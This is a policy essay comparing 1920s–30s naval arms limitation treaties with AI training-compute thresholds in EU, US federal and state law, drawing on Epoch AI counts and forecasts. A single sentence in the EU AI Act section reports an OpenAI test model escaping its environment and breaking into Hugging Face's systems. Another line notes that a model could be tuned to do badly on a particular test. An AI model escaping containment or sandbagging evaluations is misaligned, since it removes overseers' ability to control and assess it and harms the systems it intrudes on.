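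If each navy had 300,000 tons of cruisers, the United States could have thirty ships of 10,000 tons, but Britain could have seventy only if they averaged less than 4,300 tons. The British therefore wanted to allow a fixed number of 10,000-ton cruisers and limit all later ones to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. They argued that without a separate class for small cruisers, every navy would build to the higher limit, as the previous five years suggested it would.

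The Americans refused to give up the 8-inch gun. They had few overseas bases, so they wanted large ships that could travel far without refuelling. They also worried about merchant ships, which could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones. According to the *Proceedings*, Britain had forty or more liners and other large ships that it could arm. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* puts the British lead in such ships at five to one and says Jones and the Board therefore thought equal navies were far from equal sea power. The Americans also had reason to suspect the British proposal, since Britain had begun fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns before suggesting that everyone stop building them.

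On 5 July Jones told the technical committee that the United States would not discuss more than 400,000 tons of cruisers and wanted twenty-five ships of 10,000 tons. The next day the British announced that they needed seventy cruisers. Neither delegation had prepared its government for these demands. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, had been expecting eighteen large cruisers and learned of Jones's figure from the British ambassador. He told the ambassador that his administration would become a "laughing stock" if it accepted the British totals, which he had seen put at between 462,000 and 596,000 tons.

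Japan tried to mediate. By 17 July British and Japanese delegates had worked out a scheme that limited Britain to 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, plus extra tonnage in old ships. Britain would have twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan eight. The Americans seemed likely to accept it. But in London Beatty told a cabinet committee that the tonnage was too small and that the Admiralty could not accept American equality in every class. The cabinet recalled its two chief delegates, Viscount Cecil and William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty. It then announced that any equality with the United States would be temporary and must not become a precedent.

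Bridgeman returned to Geneva with a new plan that combined cruisers, destroyers and submarines in a single limit of 590,000 tons and restricted new small cruisers to 6-inch guns. The Americans calculated that Britain could use at least 426,000 tons of this for cruisers, more than it already had. In the last days Allen Dulles, the American delegation's legal adviser, suggested that a country that felt threatened by another's cruisers could recall the conference and, if it was still not satisfied, leave the treaty after a year. Cecil wanted to accept this with a mention of 8-inch guns, but the cabinet refused. The conference broke up on 4 August, and Cecil resigned from the government.

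The failure of the 1927 Geneva conference is the best evidence that having few parties does not guarantee agreement. Hall suggests that the absence of France and Italy may have made matters worse, because they might have joined Japan as mediators, or their objections might have pushed Britain and the United States together. This is speculation, but a third party with different interests can sometimes make two rivals' quarrel seem less important.

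Other causes contributed. Each navy had worked out its needs without consulting the others, and its figures became national policy before anyone had tested them. The civilian delegates were less senior than those at Washington and relied more on their admirals. Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, were on holiday at critical moments. Better preparation might have rescued the talks, but the delegates would still have had to resolve a real disagreement over whether Britain would accept equality in cruisers.

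Britain and France tried a different approach in 1928. A French naval officer pointed out that several countries planned to arm merchant ships with 6-inch guns in wartime, so limiting warships with guns of that size made little sense. The two governments took less than two months to agree on a proposal that would limit only cruisers with larger guns and submarines above 600 tons. This would leave the small cruisers Britain wanted and the small submarines France wanted without any limit. Britain also stopped objecting to the French army's trained reserves.

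The American government rejected the plan. In a note quoted in Time's *Point Blank*, it complained that the plan would limit "large cruisers which are suitable to American needs" and leave smaller ones unlimited. Many people in Washington suspected a secret alliance. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in March 1928 for fifteen new cruisers, a reduced version of a programme for seventy-one ships.

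### London, 1930

The same three governments reached agreement less than three years after Geneva. The 1929 stock market crash had made governments more anxious to save money, and this time the politicians prepared. Ramsay MacDonald, who had replaced Baldwin as prime minister, visited President Herbert Hoover in 1929 to discuss the cruiser dispute before the conference opened in London in January 1930.

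NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the resulting treaty, which set limits for the end of 1936. The table's last column gives Japan's limit as a percentage of the American one.

| Class | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
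| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Dividing cruisers into two classes made it easier to reach a deal. The United States could have eighteen of the larger type and Britain fifteen, while Britain could have more tonnage in the smaller type. If the Americans did not build their last three large cruisers, they could replace each with 15,166 tons of small ones. Britain was allowed 339,000 tons in total and the United States 323,500, which both could describe as roughly equal. Britain's total was also far below the 426,000 tons that the Americans thought it wanted in 1927.

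Japan's limit of twelve large cruisers kept it close to the 60 per cent it had accepted in battleships, but it did better in every other class. The number of countries had not changed since Geneva, so it cannot explain why one conference failed and the other succeeded. But the countries were now more willing to compromise, and they divided the ships differently.

France and Italy came to London but did not accept these limits. A cable in Papers Past reports that the old dispute over classes returned on 30 January, with France asking for a single total, Britain for limits by class and Italy for a decision on ratios first. *Compromise Plan*, also in Papers Past, describes a French compromise in which each country would state a total and divide it among classes, but could later move perhaps 10 per cent from one class to another after giving notice. The final treaty included a much narrower version,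 which allowed transfers of 10 per cent only between small cruisers and destroyers.

The harder problem was still Italy's demand for equality with France. France would not concede it, and wanted promises of protection before reducing its own figures. According to a February press report in theleansubmariner's *1930* (2022), only mutual protective agreements had any prospect of changing France's tonnage requirements. Britain and the United States had been unwilling to promise such protection in 1921. The delegates also again discussed abolishing submarines, but by mid-February that too had little chance. Italy was willing to restrict attacks on merchant ships but called the submarine the best weapon for small powers.

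France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty. All five countries agreed to postpone most new battleships until after 1936 and to build no submarine above 2,000 tons, except that each could build three of up to 2,800 tons. But Part III, which contained the limits in the table, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan.

Britain had promised to keep its destroyers below 150,000 tons, while France, just across the Channel, could build as many submarines as it could afford. Article 21 addressed this problem by letting a country that had accepted Part III exceed its limits if it believed that new construction by any outsider materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much extra tonnage it needed and why, but it didn't need their permission. They could then make proportionate increases in the same classes.

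For example, suppose Britain had responded to French submarines by adding 15,000 tons of destroyers, a tenth of its limit. The United States could then have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550, even if French submarines worried neither of them. A French decision could therefore have led to larger fleets in the Pacific. Under the Washington treaty, a signatory in Britain's position could only call a conference or, once the treaty allowed it, leave. Article 21 made it safer for three countries to agree without the other two, but their limits would last only as long as outsiders showed some restraint.

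### When every country had a seat

The League had learned how hard it was to include more navies when it tried to extend the Washington battleship limits in 1924. Seventeen countries sent naval representatives to Rome, and the meeting ended after ten days. The smaller naval powers were as unwilling as France had been to accept a permanently lower rank. The Soviet Union asked for 400,000 tons of battleships, which would have given it a larger battle fleet than any country except Britain and the United States. Hall also blames the attempt to settle naval limits for the Baltic, the Aegean, the Mediterranean and South America at one meeting.

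The Preparatory Commission worked for more than four years. In 1928 it spent much of a session on a Soviet proposal for complete disarmament, which it rejected as impractical. In December 1930 it produced the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), a treaty outline that covered land, sea and air forces together but contained no figures. Small navies gained from the delay because, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930), Britain agreed that countries with less than 100,000 tons of warships could move tonnage freely between classes, except to or from submarines. Another cruiser in a small navy could not threaten Britain, but a small country might do so by turning its whole navy into submarines.

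The general disarmament conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, with about sixty countries attending. Because it covered every kind of weapon, nearly all of them had something to gain or lose. Smaller states such as Denmark, Spain and Turkey put forward their own proposals, and no longer had to wait for five naval powers to decide whether a question concerned them. But the conference also had to deal with France's fear of Germany and Germany's demand for equal treatment. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks faded in 1934 without a treaty.

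Hall concludes that the naval treaties were vulnerable because they were "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The 1932 conference was comprehensive in both respects but produced no limits. The naval treaties did get ships scrapped, probably partly because they left out countries and weapons that would have made agreement harder.

### Rules on using submarines

Governments found it much easier to agree on how to use submarines than on how many to have. At Washington, Elihu Root, an American delegate and former secretary of state, proposed resolutions on attacks against merchant ships. These became the first four articles of a separate treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6*, 1922).

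The first article required a submarine to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and to put everyone aboard in safety before sinking it. A submarine that could not do this had to let the ship go. Under the third article, any country could try a person who broke these rules as if for piracy, even if that person had acted on a superior's orders. The fourth article declared that submarines could not in practice destroy commerce without breaking the rules, and banned their use for that purpose. The treaty invited every other country to join.

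The 1922 treaty on submarines and noxious gases could not take effect until all five signatories had ratified it. The United States, Britain, Italy and Japan did, but France did not. MacDonald told the House of Commons in May 1930 that the treaty had therefore never come into force and that no outside country had joined, according to Hansard (1930). The Swedish legal database lagen.nu's *Washington Treaty on Submarines and Noxious Gases, 1922* (1922) attributes the failure to doubts about the submarine articles. France had reason for such doubts, since Admiral de Bon had told the conference that submarines could be especially effective against an enemy's trade.

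Article 22 of the 1930 London treaty was milder because it dropped both the ban on using submarines to destroy commerce and the threat of trials for piracy. Submarines had to follow the same rules as surface warships, and had to move a merchant ship's passengers, crew and papers to safety before sinking it. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule did not protect a ship that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search.

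All five powers accepted this article, and it had no expiry date, although the treaty's limits on tonnage ended in December 1936. In November of that year, the London signatories repeated it word for word in a short protocol that any country could join. The protocol took effect at once, and each new member could join without waiting for others, which removed the weakness of 1922. By July 1938, 37 countries had joined the 11 original signatories, according to Hansard (1938). The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* dates two of the accessions slightly later but gives the same total of 48 by early 1939, counting India and the Irish Free State. The lagen.nu database entry, *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), now lists 53 parties.

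The members included nearly all the countries that had owned submarines in 1921, among them the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Peru and Brazil. Germany joined in November 1936 and the Soviet Union three months later. Landlocked Switzerland, Hungary, Nepal and Afghanistan also joined.

A limit on possession could not have attracted so many countries so easily, because it would have needed a figure for each navy, and each country would have compared its figure with its neighbours'. The protocol gave every country the same rule and did not limit the size of its fleet. A country with two submarines gave up no more than one with a hundred, and France and Italy could both accept the rule without deciding whether they were equal.

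The ease of joining was also the rule's weakness. Countries that limited their fleets had to scrap ships or leave them unbuilt in peacetime, when other governments could count them, but a country that joined the protocol had to do nothing until it was at war. By then it might have strong reasons to break its promise. Germany largely abandoned the rules within months of the start of the war in 1939. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction.

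## Which AI developers do compute thresholds cover?

Compute thresholds cover very few AI developers, as their designers intended. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation went into each major model, had found twelve developers, headquartered in four countries, with a model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two developers, both American, had a model that Epoch estimated was above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York.

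### Why lawmakers count computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for regulating AI by training compute. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute increases. Models that make fewer errors usually do better at practical tasks too. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will depend on it, so its failures can also do more harm. Training compute therefore gives a regulator some indication of how dangerous a model could be.

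A regulator can also know a model's training compute early. A large training run ties up thousands of chips, so developers plan it carefully and can estimate the total before they start, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can check the figure, because a company that rents out chips knows how long they ran and does not need to see the model or its data. Developers also have little reason to cheat by cutting compute, since that generally produces a worse model, whereas they could tune a model to do badly on one particular test and lose little.

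Finally, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures assume a low rental price and leave out staff and earlier experiments, but they seem roughly right. The head of Anthropic, a leading American developer, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch puts that model at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $25 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Few university laboratories could pay that much for one experiment. But a large company easily could, so reaching the EU's threshold is much easier than building a battleship was, because a country needed shipyards and gun factories to build one.

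Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an "initial filter". Compute predicts errors, errors predict capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is rough. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want regulators to use the threshold to choose which models to examine, and the results to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They would not use compute for many other rules, such as those on privacy or on discrimination in hiring.

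The Washington treaty limited capital ships by tonnage, which also helped determine which ships counted as capital ships. An error in the measure therefore changed how many ships a country could have. By contrast, if a compute threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to pay for some unnecessary tests.

### Working out a model's compute

The six in the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

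Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38 per cent of California's, which is 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

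By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 5,000 of these chips would take ten and a half weeks to reach the EU's threshold. Real runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model with further training, and the EU's law counts that too, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They found that refinement usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to measure a model again after every adjustment. The choice matters only near the threshold. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main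 run would pass the EU's threshold if refinement added 14 per cent, but not if it added the usual 1 per cent. In 1921 the navies similarly could not agree whether to measure submarines on the surface or submerged.

### The thresholds in law

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
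| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year for the full duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year for the full duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the relevant articles as they stood in July 2026, after amendments that did not change the threshold. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough, and can change the threshold.

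Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is open-source and does not have systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold must also notify the Commission and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

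These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when its AI Office sent formal questions to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

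The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that this exclusion became important in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI was still testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is debatable whether the Act's duties applied to that model. The Washington treaty dealt with this problem more neatly because it required governments to report a foreign order for a warship promptly after the contract was signed, long before the ship existed.

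President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 did apply before release. It required developers to tell the federal government about any run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were conducting or planning, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. No model publicly known to exceed the threshold was therefore released while the order was in force, although developers may have reported planned ones.

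California's law, SB 53, adopted the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and added a revenue test. Any developer that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. Only a developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with little revenue that borrowed money for a training run above the threshold would therefore have fewer duties than Google.

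Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, it covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP whose compute had cost more than $100 million, along with some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul negotiated changes with legislators and signed an amended act on 27 March 2026. The amended act uses California's revenue test.

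According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and large developers must also register with the state and publish a safety plan. The law is aimed at catastrophes in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

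One section of the New York law comes close to a licensing requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a model above the threshold in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement must contain the information the regulator asks for, but this section sets no limit on the model itself.

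Illinois has also passed a law, which takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

As of 4 November 2026, Congress had enacted no general rules for private AI systems (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

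### Models, developers and countries above each threshold

Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025. A count from the list gives three different totals for each threshold.

| Threshold | Models | Developers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 12 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two models above the higher threshold are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative and thinks the true value could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, which would leave xAI as the only developer above the threshold. Elsewhere, Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, but it came out too late for the list. Including it would add a model to each row but no developer or country.

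The developers above 10²⁵ FLOP are very unevenly distributed:

| Home country | Developers | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu | 4 |
| France | Mistral | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33. Google counts as American here, although much of its AI research takes place in London.

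These totals are uncertain because many developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Epoch often infers it from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If every estimate on the list were twice the true figure, only eight developers in three countries would remain above 10²⁵ FLOP. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia would drop out, and so would Saudi Arabia. The estimates could just as easily be too low. Epoch names 22 further models that might be above 10²⁵ FLOP, and eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate, so some of those eight could be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

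The count for the higher threshold is also out of date. Epoch finds that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so several other developers have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP since mid-2025. 張 expects New York's law to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of these four, only Anthropic was among the two developers that Epoch had placed above the threshold. New York has not published a list of the companies it considers covered.

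A lower threshold covers far more models. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to the EU's basic duties. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level, about ten times as many as were above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The totals also count only the developers that train models. In 1921, sixteen countries owned capital ships, but only five or six could build them. The gap between builders and users is much wider for an open-weight model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, but anyone with enough chips can run a copy.

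### The European dispute of 2023

The EU nearly failed to agree on any binding rules for these models. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on all foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. By October negotiators were discussing a tiered scheme, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Euractiv, an EU politics news site, reported that a negotiating session had broken down because large member states no longer accepted the scheme.

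Reuters then reported that the three governments had proposed, in a joint paper, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate how people used AI and to let the industry regulate the underlying models itself.

Press reports linked the French position to Mistral, a Paris company only a few months old that the government hoped would become a European rival to OpenAI. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than the models inside them. Germany also had a developer of its own to consider, the smaller Aleph Alpha.

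The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept binding duties and set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Within days, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. All 27 member states approved the text in February 2024, with France among the last to drop its reservations.

The threshold probably made the deal easier to accept. The models on Epoch's list that had appeared by then came from OpenAI, Google and Inflection, all American companies, and Mistral's models were much smaller. France, Germany and Italy could therefore agree to strict duties that did not yet apply to any European developer. But a threshold alone had not been enough, since the three countries had rejected the tiered scheme in November. The deal also included an exemption for open-source models, which suited Mistral, and let developers show compliance by following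 a code of practice. Everyone also had a reason to finish before the European elections in June 2024.

Mistral's advantage did not last. In February 2024, the month the member states approved the text, it released Mistral Large. Epoch's estimate of the model's training compute, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is too rough to show whether it is above the threshold. Mistral Large 2, released that July, is more likely to be above it, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Shortly before the duties began, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Mistral with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models the Act would affect.

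France had bargained in a similar way in 1921, when it accepted a limit on battleships that its navy had no plans to build and refused one on the submarines it wanted. In 2023 it accepted duties on a class of model that no French company had yet produced. France did not go on to build a large battle fleet, but Mistral produced a model in the regulated class within months.

### Duties and caps

The two cases differ mainly in what happens above the line. A new battleship counted against its owner's tonnage, and once a country had used up its allowance it could build no more. A developer above a compute threshold can train as many more models as it can afford, of any size, as long as it runs the tests and files the reports. The Senate draft would also let the government block a particular model, but it would not limit the number or size of the others.

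Compute thresholds also apply to developers whether or not they agree. At Washington, each government agreed to limit its own fleet and could have refused, as France did when Hughes proposed a limit on its submarines. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but it still has to meet the EU's requirements and show in some other way that it does. It could avoid them only by keeping its models out of the EU. The EU also did not need the agreement of the United States or China, although ten of the twelve developers above its threshold come from those two countries.

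Developers can still influence a law before it passes. According to 張, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's bill for a year, then publicly supported it a month after Hochul signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it was good for two large states to have similar laws. The dispute over Mistral also suggests that a government with a promising domestic developer will bargain on its behalf, much as the naval powers did for their fleets.

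A compute threshold is closer in form to the 1936 rules on submarine warfare than to the battleship ratio. Every developer above the threshold has the same duties, so nobody has to negotiate over shares. But the submarine rules applied only in wartime, whereas a regulator can check in any year whether a developer has published its safety plan, and can fine it if it hasn't.

Domestic laws are easier to undo than a treaty. Trump ended the 2023 order with a signature, whereas a country could not leave the Washington treaty before the end of 1936 and had to give two years' notice. Domestic laws also have limited reach. A developer in China that never offers its model in Europe has no duties under the EU's Act, however much compute it uses.

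In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a way to extend such laws across borders. He expects that governance of the largest training runs can focus on five to ten companies, and that each country will at first regulate its own. An international agency would then inspect these national regulatory systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power, and countries without its certification could not import the most advanced AI chips. The Washington powers similarly restricted the battleships that their shipyards could sell to countries outside their treaty. Belfield notes that many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, so his plan would depend above all on the consent of the few governments that control their exports.

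## Will the number of developers above the thresholds stay small?

The number of developers above the thresholds probably won't stay small unless lawmakers keep raising the thresholds. The EU's threshold covered three developers at the end of 2023 and twelve by mid-2025. The group that trains the largest models should stay much smaller, because each new generation costs more than the last.

### Forecasts of the number of models

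An April 2025 forecast estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median for 10²⁶ FLOP was 81. The forecasters used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that set records, attract many citations or cost a lot to train. They modelled how each year's releases would be spread over different amounts of training compute, from many small runs to a few huge ones, and counted those above each threshold.

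A month later Epoch AI published its own projection. It estimated the largest run of each future year from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest run much as they had been since 2010, so their compute would grow as the largest run did. Its median projection was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, reaching the April forecast's figure about a year earlier. The two forecasts broadly agree, but they rest on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

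Epoch also worked out a conservative and an aggressive scenario:

| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep spending that much. Three models a year come close to the largest run. Even so, 61 models pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, because a run of that size is no longer exceptional by then.

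Both forecasts are hard to check against later events, because Epoch AI's public list stops in mid-2025 and no comparable count exists for late 2026. In September 2026 Epoch still gave Grok 4's training run as the largest known. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the record by then would have been about six times as large. Either growth has slowed or, more likely, developers have trained larger models without publishing the compute figures.

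Developers certainly have enough chips. Epoch estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023). At 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would take about four days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Thirty models above the higher threshold by the start of 2027 is therefore quite plausible. The European Commission should have a better count for its own threshold, because developers must notify it of models above that threshold.

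Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which Epoch leaves for future work. That number grows more slowly than the number of models because the same companies keep releasing new models. At the end of 2023, Epoch's list would have had four models from three developers. By mid-2025 the number of models had grown eightfold but the number of developers only fourfold. If the higher threshold follows the same path, the 30 models projected for the start of 2027 would come from about a dozen developers. Extending the pattern to 235 models gives a little over forty developers by 2030. That is a guess from two data points, and it includes developers that have since stopped competing, as Inflection did in 2024 when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

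### What a run at the threshold costs

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run has changed. In mid-2023 an H100 cost between $24,000 and $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and Epoch assumes that such hardware loses 36 per cent of its value each year. At a price of $36,000, a year's use cost about $13,000. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, the chip would perform about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year. The training run therefore needed 800 chips for a year, or more chips for a shorter time, and cost about $10 million.

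Epoch expects the computing power that a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year. Applying that rate gives these costs:

| Rule | Threshold | Cost when adopted | Cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $97 million | $42 million (order revoked) |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $9 million | $4 million |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $59 million | $42 million |

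The estimates leave out electricity, staff and failed experiments. They also depend on how fully the developer uses its chips. A training run at the EU's threshold could have cost from $5 million to $28 million in mid-2023, across Epoch's full range of prices and running speeds.

The fall since then may be smaller than the table suggests. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, which is more than an H100 cost in 2023. The $35 billion also paid for buildings and power equipment, which explains part of the difference, but demand for chips has also kept prices high.

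Even if the price of a training run at California's threshold had not fallen, the largest developers could easily afford it. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, about $109 million a day, it would spend the price of such a run in less than ten hours.

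Battleships became more expensive with each generation. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 cost less than £2 million, while the Admiralty's price for a battleship in 1923 was £7 million, although wartime inflation accounts for part of the rise. A country could not wait for battleships to become affordable, because a ship built to a 1906 design in 1923 would have been somewhat cheaper than one built to a new design, but useless against it.

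The largest AI models resemble battleships in this respect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But the laws apply from a fixed number of training operations, and that amount of computing tends to get cheaper. A company that can't afford to compete with OpenAI or Google may therefore still be able to afford a training run that brings it under the same law.

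### A threshold that moves with the largest run

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. In the April 2025 forecast, the median stays between 14 and 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's median scenario has 11 in 2030, and its aggressive scenario has more than 50.

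In mid-2025 the largest run on Epoch's list was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the relative threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵. Six models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had estimates at least that high. The eight models without estimates all came from Google and OpenAI, which were already covered. The threshold would therefore have covered five developers, all American, instead of twelve in four countries. Mistral and the three Chinese developers would have had no duties under it.

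The drawback is that one company's decisions would change the duties of all the others. If xAI had followed Grok-3 with a run ten times larger, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and every other model on the list would have fallen below it without becoming any safer. A developer planning a run could not be sure whether the rule would apply to the finished model. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a new fixed threshold each year, and the European Commission already has the power to change the EU's threshold.

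### Rules for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms train models at the leading edge.

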